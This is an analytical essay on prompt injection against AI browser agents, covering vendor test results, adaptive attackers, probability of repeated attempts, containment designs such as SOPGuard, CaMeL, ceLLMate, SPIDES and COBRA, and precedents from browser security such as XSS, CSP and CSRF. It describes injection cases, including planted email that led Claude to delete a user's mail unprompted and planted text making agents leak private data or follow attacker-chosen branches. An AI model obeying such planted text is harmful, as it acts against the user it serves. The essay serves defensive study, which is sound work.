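The August 2025 figures come from Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. In one successful attack, an email that seemed to come from the user's employer asked for a mailbox clean-up, and Claude deleted the user's mail without asking for confirmation. The new safeguards stopped that attack and cut the success rate from 35.7% to zero on a small set of four browser-specific attack types, such as instructions in hidden form fields or tab titles. They roughly halved the overall rate, to 11.2%, which Willison (2025) called "still a catastrophic failure rate". That figure came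 from a mode in which Claude acted without asking for approval, which was not how most people in the pilot were meant to use it.

Training had clearly made a difference by July 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports that, in the same 129 scenarios without safeguards, Opus 4.8 failed 31.5% of the time and Opus 5 failed 3.70%. More capable models were not always more resistant. Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models at the time, failed 29.7% of the time without safeguards, while the cheaper Sonnet 5 failed 0.93%.

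Some of the improvement may come from the choice of attacks, though. In the September version of the test, the testers had developed the attacks against Opus 4.7. If they built the July attacks the same way, those attacks would probably work better against Opus 4.8, a close relative of Opus 4.7, than against a newer generation of models. Anthropic describes this effect in another test, where models that people had attacked directly did worse than models on which the same attacks were reused.

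The newest models seem to continue the trend. Opus 5.5 roughly matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, which came out on September 22. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reported an improvement in Haiku 5.5, a small model for quick and repetitive work. Anthropic released a successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), so the table's last row no longer describes its most capable public model.

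### How much the test matters

The table doesn't show one continuous decline, because Anthropic changed the test several times. In November 2025, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 1.4% of the time with the best safeguards then available. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a rate of 16.7% for the same model with safeguards from November 2025. The later test used stronger attacks supplied by professional testers, and the old safeguards hardly helped against them, since the rate without safeguards was 17.6%. The two tests also differed in how the model reasoned and how Anthropic graded the results, but those changes seem unlikely to explain a twelvefold increase.

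People who relied on the extension in November 2025 couldn't have known that a harder test would produce such a different figure. A harder test could also change the zeros from 2026. Anthropic sensibly retired its original test after recent models reached 0% on it even without the extra safeguards, since a test that every model passes can't reveal further progress. But each new test can cover only the attacks that its makers have thought of.

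Failure rates also depend on whether they count attempts or scenarios. According to *Prompt Injection Robustness*, hugobowne's unofficial notes on an earlier system card, Opus 4.6 failed 80.41% of the time in a browser without safeguards and 7.43% with them. These percentages correspond to 119 and 11 out of 148, so they probably count scenarios in which at least one attack worked. Opus 4.8's 31.5% in July is a share of attempts. The successful ones fell in 81 of the 129 scenarios, so its rate by scenario would be 63%.

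The Decoder called the 0% result for Opus 5 "a big deal", and it is one compared with 2025, but the true failure rate may still be above zero. When testers see no failures in n independent trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). For the 1,100 attempts on Fable 5.1, that limit is about 0.3%. But the ten attempts at each scenario resemble one another, so it is safer to use the 110 scenarios as n, which gives about 2.7%. Both figures assume that the scenarios are a fair sample of what attackers will do, which nobody can check in advance.

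The product may also switch to a weaker model during a task. When certain filters flag a request as touching on cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic passes it from Fable 5.1 to an older model. Anthropic found that 21 of the 29 attacks that succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards came in sessions that had switched to an older model, usually Opus 4.8. This precaution therefore made the agent somewhat easier to attack. Anthropic can presumably fix this by passing such requests to a more resistant model.

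### What happens when attackers adapt

In an adaptive attack, the tester keeps revising the attack until something works, as a determined attacker would. Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve published defences this way. The defences included special prompts, extra training and filters, and were designed to stop prompt injection and jailbreaks, in which the user rather than a third party tries to make a model break its rules. Most of their developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers to tune attacks to each defence, Nasr and colleagues succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Vendors are at a basic disadvantage because they have to release a defence first, and attackers can then design around it.

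Results from 2026 show that current models have the same problem, at least when they write code. The security company Gray Swan makes an automated attacker called Shade, which combines reinforcement learning with search and human ideas. Anthropic reported Shade's results on 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. Gray Swan then trained a stronger version of Shade for longer and on more varied attacks. The rates below are for models that reason before answering.

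| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes | Scenarios that failed at least once, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% | 39 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5's training was the same in the first two columns, but a better attacker cut the share of attempts the model resisted from 97% to 9%. The probes then stopped most of the attacks on Opus 5, but at least one still succeeded in every scenario. Without the probes, Sonnet 5 was much more resistant than the other models, and adding them helped little.

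Anthropic considers this a useful stress test but too generous to the attacker, because Shade practised on the same 40 scenarios that Gray Swan used to test the models. A real attacker doesn't know exactly what the victim will ask the agent to do, and hundreds of attempts might attract attention. This is a reasonable objection to treating 90.93% as a forecast, but it is weaker for a browser that anyone can install, because an attacker can practise in private, as Zenity did with its calendar invitation.

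All the successful attacks on Fable 5.1 came through the older model, which handled the requests that the filter passed on. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself, and no attack succeeded in any of them. Those requests may have differed from the ones passed on, and an attacker trained for longer might still find a weakness. But the result is some evidence that a newer model can withstand an attacker that defeats its predecessors.

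In Anthropic's September test of its browser agent, the testers reused attacks they had developed against Opus 4.7, so nobody revised an attack to get past Fable 5.1 or the automatic mode. In the same document, Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". The 0% result therefore shows that the safeguards stop strong attacks designed for an older model. It provides much less evidence about an attacker who buys a subscription and spends a month attacking the current model.

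### How other companies' models compare

Gray Swan's benchmark suggests that some vendors train their agents to resist deception much better than others do, so the choice of product matters a great deal. Gray Swan built the benchmark from attacks submitted in public competitions, working with the British and American governments' AI testing institutes and several model developers. The benchmark covers coding, using software tools and controlling a computer through its screen, but has no separate browser category.

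In the version that Anthropic reported in July, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the most resistant model from another company, and 20.0% for Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A single attempt against Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5. With 15 attempts, the rates for the two less capable versions of GPT-5.6 were 30.4% and 43.9%.

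By September, Gray Swan had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 failed 1.0% of the time within 15 attempts and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash 9.2%, while most models from other companies failed between 24% and 53% of the time. Opus 5's failure rate had more than doubled, to 4.8%. The larger set of attacks probably explains much of the increase, although Opus 5 could also pass some requests to an older model in the newer test.

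Anthropic helped build the benchmark and published these comparisons, in which its own models came first. However, Gray Swan ran the September tests, and Anthropic left out models that competitors had attacked directly, because their scores would look unfairly bad. The comparisons don't include GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so they can't be used to rank the vendors' current products. They show that companies with access to similar research had very different results by mid-2026, so a good part of the risk at that time was within each vendor's control.

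### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

A low success rate per attempt may not protect anyone if the attacker can keep trying. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the next. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1% of attacks succeed, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At 0.1%, that chance falls to about 10%, and the attacker needs 1,000 attempts to reach 63%. Having to try ten times as often may discourage a petty thief, but not someone who has automated the attack. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that a 1% rate "still represents meaningful risk".

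Published tests show that real attempts are not independent. The table below compares the formula's prediction with the measured share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded. The Opus 4.6 figures, reported by VentureBeat, come from a test in which the model controlled a computer through its screen.

| Test | Rate per attempt | Attempts | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, controlling a computer | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
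| Opus 4.8, browser | 31.5% | 10 | 98% | 63% |
| Opus 5, browser | 3.70% | 10 | 31% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's benchmark | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20% |

The formula predicts too many failures in every row because successful attacks cluster in a few scenarios. Opus 5 gave way in about 48 of 1,290 browser attempts, all within 11 scenarios, and resisted all ten attempts in each of the others. As an extreme example, if one website in a hundred always defeats the agent and the other 99 never do, the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who makes 100 attempts on a randomly chosen site still has only a 1% chance of succeeding at least once, but the formula gives 63%.

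But the formula can also predict far too few failures, because it doesn't account for an attacker who learns from failed attempts. In Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email test, unrevised emails succeeded 0.67% of the time, from which the formula predicts a success rate of about 26% over the 45 tries allowed. The attacker reached 96.7% by using each failure to improve the next email. An attacker who finds one of Opus 5's 11 weak scenarios can likewise keep returning to it.

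An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can also spread attempts across many people. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If 100,000 people's agents read such an email and each has a 0.1% chance of obeying it, the attacker can expect about 100 victims. That average holds even if the attempts aren't independent, but the number of victims then varies more from one email to the next. Many of those agents run the same model and do similar tasks, so an email that fools one may fool thousands, while most emails fool none.

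These calculations assume that the agent encounters an attack. Most web pages contain none, so the chance of harm in an ordinary task is much lower than any rate in a vendor's test. The published browser rates also don't count the legitimate actions that the automatic mode blocks by mistake. A vendor could reach 0% by blocking nearly everything, so readers also need a measure of how much useful work the agent still completes.

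## Whether the browser can contain a deceived agent

Training leaves some chance that planted text will deceive the agent. An architectural defence uses ordinary code outside the model to limit the harm when that happens. Several research groups built prototypes of these defences for browser agents in 2025 and 2026. The best ones stopped every attack in their own tests, even when the testers dictated the agent's actions. But the agents finished fewer tasks, users had to answer more questions, or websites had to do extra work.

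### How easily data crosses between sites

Before trying to solve the problem, Wang and colleagues measured it with SOPBench, a benchmark that imitates an ordinary sequence of tasks. The user has the agent do a task on a page with private data, such as a bank account, and then another on a page where strangers can write, such as a Reddit thread. Text planted on the second page is meant to make the agent write the private data there. The benchmark combines ten kinds of private page with five kinds of destination, for 50 pairs. Most of the pages were synthetic, which kept real people's data out of the tests.

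The tests covered five browsers and six models. Three were open-source browsers: BrowserOS and two older research agents, VisualWebArena and SeeAct. Each of these was run 100 times with each model. The other two, Comet and Atlas, were run only three times per browser-model pair because someone had to carry out each run by hand. A run counted as a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted, so the rates exclude partial leaks.

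BrowserOS's results with GPT-5.4 show how much the rates varied:

| Private page and destination | Handwritten attack | Optimised attack |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment records to Reddit | 3% | 49% |
| Email to Reddit | 28% | 68% |
| Bank to GitHub | 78% | 88% |
| Bank to Google Forms | 100% | 100% |

In the optimised attacks, a second model revised the planted text after seeing the result of each attempt. The recruitment records looked fairly safe until these revisions. Google Forms probably had the worst results because the user had already asked the agent to fill in the form, so the attacker only had to change what the agent entered.

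Three runs are too few to show much about any single pair, but the totals are more informative. Atlas leaked the data in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet did so in 92 of 150 when it used Claude Sonnet 4.6. Vendors have since released models that resist injection better, so these rates describe the products of early 2026.

A smaller test, with no attacker, used the passive violation described earlier, in which the agent's summary of a page includes an embedded frame from another site. BrowserOS copied the frame's private data into the outer page every time, with all three models tested. Training against injections can't prevent this, because nobody has injected anything. The agent did more or less what the user asked, and the harm arose because the user had no reason to think about who owned the frame. The result is specific to frames, since Wang and colleagues saw no leaks when the agent visited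 two clean pages one after the other.

They also tried five detectors for planted text, and none was reliable. One of them, WebSentinel, missed at most 1% of the contaminated pages but wrongly flagged 6% to 44% of the clean ones, depending on the site.

### How SOPGuard follows the data

SOPGuard, the origin check that Wang and colleagues added to BrowserOS, works in four steps:

1. **Labelling.** When the agent reads a page, the browser stores the content together with the page's origin.
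2. **Propagation.** When the agent makes something new from what it has read, such as a summary, the new item inherits the origins of everything that went into it.
3. **Check.** Before the agent types text into a page, the browser compares the text's origins with the page's own.
4. **Confirmation.** If any of them differ, the browser stops and shows a pop-up that names the origins involved. The user can approve or deny the action.

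Suppose the agent calculates an average from figures on two sites, A and B. The average then carries both sites' labels, {A, B}. The agent can't type it into a page on either site without asking, because the average also carries the other site's label.

On SOPBench, SOPGuard reduced the leak rate to zero for both planted text and embedded frames. Tasks took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. On three standard sets of web tasks, BrowserOS's scores changed by at most 1.2 percentage points and sometimes rose. BrowserOS also completed all 100 harmless tasks involving several origins, with and without SOPGuard.

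The differences in usefulness were not statistically significant, but five runs of each test could easily miss a small loss. BrowserOS scored only 16% to 53% on the standard tasks to begin with. The tests are therefore weak evidence about how much SOPGuard would reduce the usefulness of a more capable agent, which might attempt longer tasks that move between sites more often.

### Whether labels survive a paraphrase

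Code can easily label the source of text that the agent copies word for word, but it can't trace a paraphrase such as "she has about four thousand pounds left" to a bank page that showed a balance of £4,012. SOPGuard handles this by having the model identify which earlier items it used for each new one. The final check is ordinary code, but the labels it checks may depend on answers from a model that has read the attacker's text.

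The browser could avoid this by labelling everything the agent writes with every origin it has visited. No source would be missed, but a user who checked their bank account in the morning would get warnings about unrelated forms all afternoon. Wang and colleagues tested this method for comparison and found it poor at identifying the true sources. Trail of Bits' rule, which limits requests according to how many origins have entered the conversation, is based on the same cautious assumption that any of those origins could have influenced the agent.

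Wang and colleagues scored the model's labelling by dividing the number of origins in both the true and predicted lists by the number in either list. If a text came from the bank and the mailbox and the model named only the mailbox, it scored ½. GPT-5.4 and OpenAI's o3 averaged at least 0.955 with anywhere from two to ten origins. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini was less accurate.

Many mistakes would do no harm. In the example with the missing bank label, SOPGuard would still stop the agent from typing the text into a shop's page, because the mailbox is also a different origin from the shop. Text can leak only if it loses the labels of every origin other than the page receiving it.

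An adaptive attack used planted text designed to make the agent leak data and to make the labelling step attribute that data to the page the agent was about to write on. Handwritten versions hardly raised the leak rate in 100 sampled cases, while optimised versions raised it slightly but needed many more attempts.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better attacks may exist, including ones that corrupt a label earlier in the task. That caution seems right, given how much better the stronger version of Shade did against Opus 5. They also leave open how to make labelling reliable with weaker models and how to reduce the cost of the extra model calls.

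### Fixing the plan before the agent reads anything

CaMeL, a framework that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes its parts. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second, quarantined model extracts values from the untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary code runs the program and labels each value with its source and permitted readers. A policy checks those labels before allowing or denying each action.

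Suppose the user asks an agent to send meeting notes to a colleague. The program finds the notes, looks up the colleague's address and sends the message. Text hidden in the notes can't add a second recipient, because the planner has finished before the program opens the notes. The text might still trick the quarantined model into returning a wrong value, and the labels and policies are meant to limit the damage.

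The design works well for agents whose tools have clear meanings, such as "send email" or "read calendar". *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that uses such tools, while performing comparably on the tasks.

Browsers are harder because the same click may open a photograph or confirm a payment, depending on a page the planner isn't allowed to see. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by having the planner write instructions in advance for whatever the agent might encounter, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. Their plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo.

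They report that the isolated agent kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but that figure allows five attempts at each task. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without isolation, the isolated version completed 62 in at least one of five attempts and only 31 (28%) on the first. The first-attempt rate is closer to what a user would experience, since users wouldn't want an agent to try booking the same flight five times. Results depended mainly on the planning model, so newer models have probably narrowed the gap.

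### Letting websites define the permitted actions

*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) checks the requests that the browser sends to websites, rather than the agent's clicks. A request often shows what a click is meant to do, which can't be determined from the click's position on the screen. For example, one kind of request to GitLab, a code-hosting service, always means "add a new access key to this account".

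ceLLMate needs each website to publish an "agent sitemap", which matches its requests to named actions. The website, or another trusted party, also writes policies, such as one that allows purchases up to a chosen amount. Before a task begins, a model that sees only the user's request and the policy descriptions chooses the smallest set of policies that will do the job. The user confirms the choice, and a browser extension then blocks requests that the chosen policies don't allow.

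To test the blocking, Meng and colleagues wrote scripts that behaved like an agent under an attacker's complete control. The user had asked only for a comment or an upvote on a GitLab issue, but the scripts attempted 12 harmful actions, such as deleting a project or adding the attacker as a collaborator. ceLLMate blocked all 12. Pages took 7.25% to 15% longer to load, depending on the size of the sitemap.

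Choosing the policies was less reliable. In a separate test of 209 tasks on shopping, travel and code-hosting sites, three models each chose correctly more than 94% of the time in every category. In one error, a model confused a wish list with a shopping cart. Such a mistake can let the agent do something the task doesn't require, but planted text can't cause it, because the model chooses the policies before the agent visits any page.

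The greater difficulty is getting websites to take part. Meng and colleagues wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand. Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks*, built a program that drafts sitemaps by exploring a site, and its drafts contained every operation needed for 18 of 25 website tasks. They also point out that sites that earn money from advertising may not want to help agents replace human visitors. If containment depends on sitemaps, browser vendors can't provide it alone, even if they all agree on a rule.

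### One delivery address under three designs

Suppose the user asks the agent to copy a new address from a friend's email into a shop's order form. The mailbox and the shop have different origins, so the task needs a cross-origin flow.

With SOPGuard, the address gets the mailbox's label when the agent reads the email. When the agent starts typing the address into the form, the browser detects that the label doesn't match the form and asks the user for approval. Once the user approves, the agent continues.

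Under Trail of Bits' rule, opening the email puts the mailbox on the conversation's list of origins. The agent may then send requests only to the mailbox, so it can't open the shop. If the user supplies both pages, the list contains two origins and the agent can't send the form. The user has to copy the address by hand.

Chrome's origin sets should allow the task without prompting the user about the data, since the request makes both sites relevant. Chrome may still pause before the purchase.

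Suppose the inbox also shows a login code, and planted text in a product review tells the agent to post that code as a public question about the product. The table shows how each published design would handle both cases, as deduced from its rules rather than tested.

| Design | Copying the address | Posting the login code |
|---|---|---|
| SOPGuard | Asks the user | Asks the user, naming the same two sites |
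| Trail of Bits' rule | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Chrome's origin sets | Allow it | Allow it, although another check may stop it |

SOPGuard gives the user a chance to stop the theft, but the pop-up that Wang and colleagues describe shows the origins, which are the same in both cases. A user who has just approved a transfer from the mailbox to the shop might well approve another. Showing the exact text being transferred would help, at least when it is short.

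Chrome's lists can't separate the two cases either, because they limit which sites receive data but not what data each site receives. That leaves the decision to the critic, the model that checks whether an action serves the user's request. The critic has a good chance of blocking the attack here, since posting a public question has little to do with an address, but again, this isn't guaranteed. Roesner and Kohlbrenner's doubts about how Chrome decides which sites are relevant don't affect this example, because the user has named both sites. The lists would be more useful if the planted text tried to send the code to the attacker's own site, which isn't part of the task.

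### Attacks that stay within one site

Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, tested SOPGuard on 28 interlinked imitation websites with 56 attacks, 26 of which stayed within one site. The test was harsh on the defence because, in 50 of the attacks, the testers replaced the model's choice with the attacker's actions as soon as planted text reached the model. Between 53.2% and 73.2% of all attacks succeeded, depending on the model.

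In one of them, a private message on a social network led the agent to copy the user's recovery email address into their public profile. Because the address was copied within a single site, SOPGuard never prompted the user for approval, and the attack worked in all 25 runs.

These rates are consistent with the zero on SOPBench, because half of the new attacks tried to cause unwanted actions instead of leaks, and Wang and colleagues didn't design SOPGuard to stop such actions. The retest shows how much damage is still possible in a browser that extends the same-origin policy to its agent.

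Zingrillo and colleagues found the same gap with a different defence, COBRA, which builds on CaMeL. When COBRA limited the agent to approved sites, it blocked all five attacks that went to another site but none of the 14 that misused the site the agent was already on. With sitemaps describing each site's operations, it blocked all 19.

SPIDES, the defence Zverev and colleagues propose, needs even more detail from websites. A shop, for instance, would mark its own text as trusted, its customers' reviews as untrusted, and a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. The browser shows the agent placeholders instead of untrusted and private items. The agent can ask to see a hidden item, but once it has read untrusted text, it needs the user's approval for any action that could use the user's account.

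SPIDES stopped all 56 attacks with all five models tested. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the agent completed 86% of the harmless tasks, compared with about 91% without a defence. The estimated cost of running the models roughly doubled. This is the best evidence so far that a browser can contain a deceived agent while still letting it do useful work in the user's accounts. But the tests used imitation websites whose labels were all correct. A real site that marked one review section as trusted would make the agent vulnerable again.

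### Wrong choices that break no data rule

A plan written in advance stops an attacker from adding steps, but the attacker may still influence which of the existing steps the agent takes. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering and demonstrated it with a fake cookie banner inside an advertisement. Their plans included a step for handling cookie banners, so the agent clicked the advertisement and arrived at the attacker's site.

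Zingrillo and colleagues built a benchmark for such attacks, and 65 of 74 (87.8%) succeeded against the CaMeL-style agent. COBRA sets separate limits for each branch of the plan before the agent reads any untrusted page. For example, the branch that closes a cookie banner might not be allowed to contact a new site. None of the 199 attacks in the full benchmark succeeded against COBRA.

Those limits depend on how well the planner interprets the request. The researchers checked 30 cases by hand and found that the planner set suitable limits in 28, was too strict in one and was too permissive in one. COBRA also made the agent less capable. Using only Claude Sonnet 5, it completed 38.8% of 361 computer tasks in up to five attempts, while an ordinary agent using the same model completed 51.0%.

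Even perfect limits on requests can't establish that a statement is true. If the email about the friend's new address is a forgery, the agent visits the right shop and fills in the right field, but the parcel goes to the attacker. SOPGuard would show its usual pop-up, the agent would stay within Chrome's origin sets, and a sitemap would allow the order as an ordinary one. The refund request that Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe poses the same problem, as does free text. Meng and colleagues concede that a policy that lets the agent comment on an issue can't check what the comment says.

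Code can still limit the loss from such a mistake. ceLLMate can cap the price of an order and also count orders, since a $50 cap alone would let an attacker place two $49 orders.

### People who approve by habit

SOPGuard and SPIDES both leave some decisions to the user, so their success in practice depends on how carefully people answer. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who approves every harmless request and recognises every harmful one. If real users wrongly approve 20% of harmful requests, 20% of the attacks that reach a prompt will get past it.

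Roesner and Kohlbrenner cite research on warnings and repeated permission requests that gives reason to expect such errors, but it doesn't include an error rate for these prompts.

Unnecessary questions probably strengthen the habit of clicking "Approve". In one harmless task, the agent had to check a discount by looking up a product from one site on another. SOPGuard interrupted all 25 runs, asking for 33 approvals in total. SPIDES asked for none in 21 of its 25 runs of the same task. Because attacks are rare, a user would see many prompts that should be approved before seeing one that should be rejected.

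Across all the tasks, however, SPIDES required more approvals, averaging 1.84 per completed task to SOPGuard's 0.22. With SPIDES, someone who gave the agent ten tasks a day would answer about 18 prompts. SOPGuard requires fewer partly because it doesn't check anything that happens within a site. When Zverev and colleagues made SOPGuard request approval often enough to match SPIDES's protection, with a limit of eight approvals per task, SPIDES completed more tasks with every model. Detailed labels from websites therefore reduce but don't eliminate the approvals needed for a given level of safety.

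When and how a system asks the user a question may matter as much as how many it asks. ceLLMate asks once, before the agent has read anything an attacker could have written. COBRA sometimes asks for information instead of permission. When a user told it to send an order to the saved delivery address, it asked the user for the address because it couldn't rule out that someone had tampered with the saved one.

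Zingrillo and colleagues tested this with a simulated user on 11 tasks. When the user supplied the missing value, COBRA completed 10 of them, and no attack succeeded. When the user told COBRA to rely on the saved record instead, it stopped safely every time and completed none. Users can't type an address out of habit, as they might click "Approve", but they then have to do the work they wanted the agent to do.

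## How browsers dealt with page scripts and plugins

Browser makers have faced a similar problem twice before, with page scripts and plugins. Both made the web more useful but let strangers' content run on the user's computer with dangerous powers. Browser makers kept scripts and spent more than twenty years limiting what a hostile one could reach. They patched plugins such as Adobe's Flash for almost as long, then withdrew them. These histories suggest what containing agents would require and what would have to happen before vendors could give them up.

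### A rule that one company introduced

The same-origin policy dates from 1995, the year Netscape added JavaScript to its browser. Because the policy only compares origins, the browser never had to tell harmless scripts from hostile ones.

Netscape introduced the same-origin policy, other browser makers copied it, and the internet's standards body published a formal definition of an origin only in December 2011. Even then, Roesner and Kohlbrenner note, browsers differed in small ways in how they applied the policy because it affects so many features. People who want a common rule for agents cite the policy as their model, but its history suggests that one vendor can start without waiting for the others. It probably helped that early web pages had little need to read each other's contents, so the rule caused users almost no inconvenience. A similar rule for agents would interrupt tasks that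 users ask for every day.

Cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, two attacks that Trail of Bits compares with prompt injection, both work without breaking the same-origin policy. Websites and browsers needed other defences against them, and an agent bound by the policy would need other defences too. Trail of Bits describes the policy as a response to these attacks, but it already existed when Microsoft engineers first described cross-site scripting, which Dark Reading's *Security 101* dates to January 2000.

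### Hostile scripts in trusted pages

In cross-site scripting, or XSS, an attacker gets a website to include a script in one of its own pages. Suppose a shop copies customers' reviews into its product pages exactly as written. If a review contains code, the browser gives that code the shop's origin, because the shop sent it. The same-origin policy then allows the script to read whatever a signed-in customer sees and place orders in their name.

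XSS is the closest precedent for prompt injection. In both, a stranger's text enters a page that the user trusts, and software treats it as instructions. Trail of Bits compares its Instagram attack to persistent XSS, in which planted text stays on a site and affects people who open the page later.

The basic remedy is escaping. Before a website inserts a stranger's text into a page, it replaces the characters that could begin a piece of code with equivalents that the browser only displays. The website has to do this everywhere outside text enters a page, because one missed place is enough for an attack. The right replacement also depends on where the text goes. Microsoft's *Fixing the script* (2026) explains that text made safe for the body of a page can still run as code inside a script or a link. A site may also reuse the text later, somewhere its programmers didn't expect.

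After 25 years, many websites still get this wrong. MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that catalogues software flaws, put XSS first in its *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses*. Scott Helme, a security researcher, found that XSS had ranked in the top four in every edition since 2010. It accounted for more than 8,000 of the 48,185 software flaws published in 2025, or about one in six, according to The Stack. Most came from older software and from add-ons for WordPress, a program for building websites. Large companies have the problem too. Microsoft's *Why XSS still matters* (2025) reports that the company had more than 970 XSS cases between January 2024 and mid-2025, and that XSS made up 15% of its important or critical cases in the year to July 2025.

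These figures measure how often people find XSS flaws, which is a poor guide to how much harm the flaws do. MITRE (2025) ranks XSS only tenth among weaknesses attackers are known to exploit.

Google has prevented XSS much better than most companies. It builds many applications on shared frameworks that stop programmers from putting raw text into a page by mistake. Google's *Secure by Design* reports that hundreds of these applications together averaged less than one XSS report a year over three years. Google calls the ease of mixing code and data one of the web's "original sins". A platform can therefore have this basic flaw and still be safe enough for private mail, at least where one company controls all the code. But Google's method depends on the fixed syntax of HTML and JavaScript, which lets its tools determine what would count as code in each position.

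### A second layer, and a filter that failed

Some XSS bugs get past escaping, so browsers added a second layer called Content Security Policy, or CSP. The website sends rules about which scripts may run, and the browser blocks the rest. On Google's security blog, Weichselbaum and Ross (2016) present CSP as a safeguard for when a bug has slipped through. In one strict form, the site puts a new random code in every page and marks its own scripts with it. An injected script lacks the code, so the browser won't run it.

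Few websites have an effective Content Security Policy (CSP). *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!* (Spagnuolo and Janc, 2016) found that attackers could bypass 94.72% of the distinct policies it examined. HTTP Archive's *Security* found CSP on 21.9% of websites in 2025, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Among the policies that restricted scripts, 92% included unsafe-inline, which generally allows scripts written directly into a page to run, as injected scripts often are.

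Report URI's *10 years of watching the web* found the same setting in 46.8% of policies in June 2026. (Report URI, which Helme founded, sells CSP monitoring.) The two figures differ at least partly because Report URI counted every policy, including those that don't restrict scripts at all. Modern browsers ignore the setting when a policy also uses random codes, so neither figure is the share of useless policies.

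CSP seems to have helped Google, although its effect is hard to separate from that of the company's other measures. XSS accounted for 35.6% of Google's payments to outside researchers in 2018, according to slides by Weichselbaum. Report URI's *Google chose CSP* gives 30% for that year and 4.1% for 2023.

Browser makers also tried to detect XSS attacks. In about 2010, Chrome added a filter called the XSS Auditor, which looked for signs that a script in a page had come from an attacker. Researchers kept finding ways around it, it sometimes broke legitimate pages, and Google removed it in 2019. This is a discouraging precedent for prompt injection detectors, because the Auditor had the easier task of examining a formal language. Microsoft now describes effective defence against XSS as "controlling execution, not filtering strings".

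### Requests sent in the user's name

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) exploits a different gap. The same-origin policy stops a hostile page from reading the bank's data, but not from sending the bank a request. Browsers used to attach the bank's cookie to such a request even though another site had caused it, so the request looked like an instruction from a signed-in customer.

Websites could protect themselves by putting a secret value in each of their forms and rejecting any request without it. A cookie setting called SameSite let browsers do much of this work. When it is set to Lax, the browser omits the cookie from most requests that begin on another site, but still sends it when the user follows a link.

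Google announced in May 2019 that Chrome would treat cookies with no SameSite label as Lax, and began enforcing the change in February 2020, according to Chromium Blog's *SameSite Cookie Changes in February 2020* (2020). Google suspended the change in April 2020 because it had broken some websites at the start of the pandemic. Chromium Blog's *Resuming SameSite Cookie Changes in July* (2020) set July 14 as the new date. In 2021 Google removed the settings for turning off the new default, according to its *SameSite Updates* (2019). Mozilla was more hesitant. In May 2020 only Firefox's early test version had the change, some sites broke, and Mozilla had no date for a general release (Veditz, 2020).

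One vendor could therefore change the default alone, but the change took about two years and required much patience from website operators. MITRE still ranks CSRF third among software weaknesses, although none of the CSRF flaws in its data appears in the US government's list of exploited flaws.

SameSite does little against a misled agent. The browser checks where a request began, and an agent that opens the bank's site and clicks the transfer button makes the request from the bank's own page, so the browser attaches the cookie as usual. Trail of Bits calls its theft of data from another site "functionally identical" to CSRF, but the agent's version is worse in one way because the agent can also read the bank's reply and pass it to the attacker, which a forged request doesn't allow.

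### A browser designed to survive an attack

A web page can also take control of the browser by exploiting a bug in its code. In most browsers of 2008, the attacker could then do almost anything on the computer that the user could. Chromium Blog's *A new approach to browser security* (2008) explains that Google's developers considered perfect code almost impossible in such a large project, so they designed Chrome to limit the damage a bug could cause.

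*The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis) describes a browser with two parts. The rendering engine, which acts only for the web, reads pages, runs scripts and decodes images inside a sandbox. The browser kernel acts for the user, holding cookies and passwords and controlling access to files and the network. The paper assumes that the attacker already knows an unpatched flaw and has brought the user to a hostile page. An attacker who took over the engine would still need the kernel's permission to read a file.

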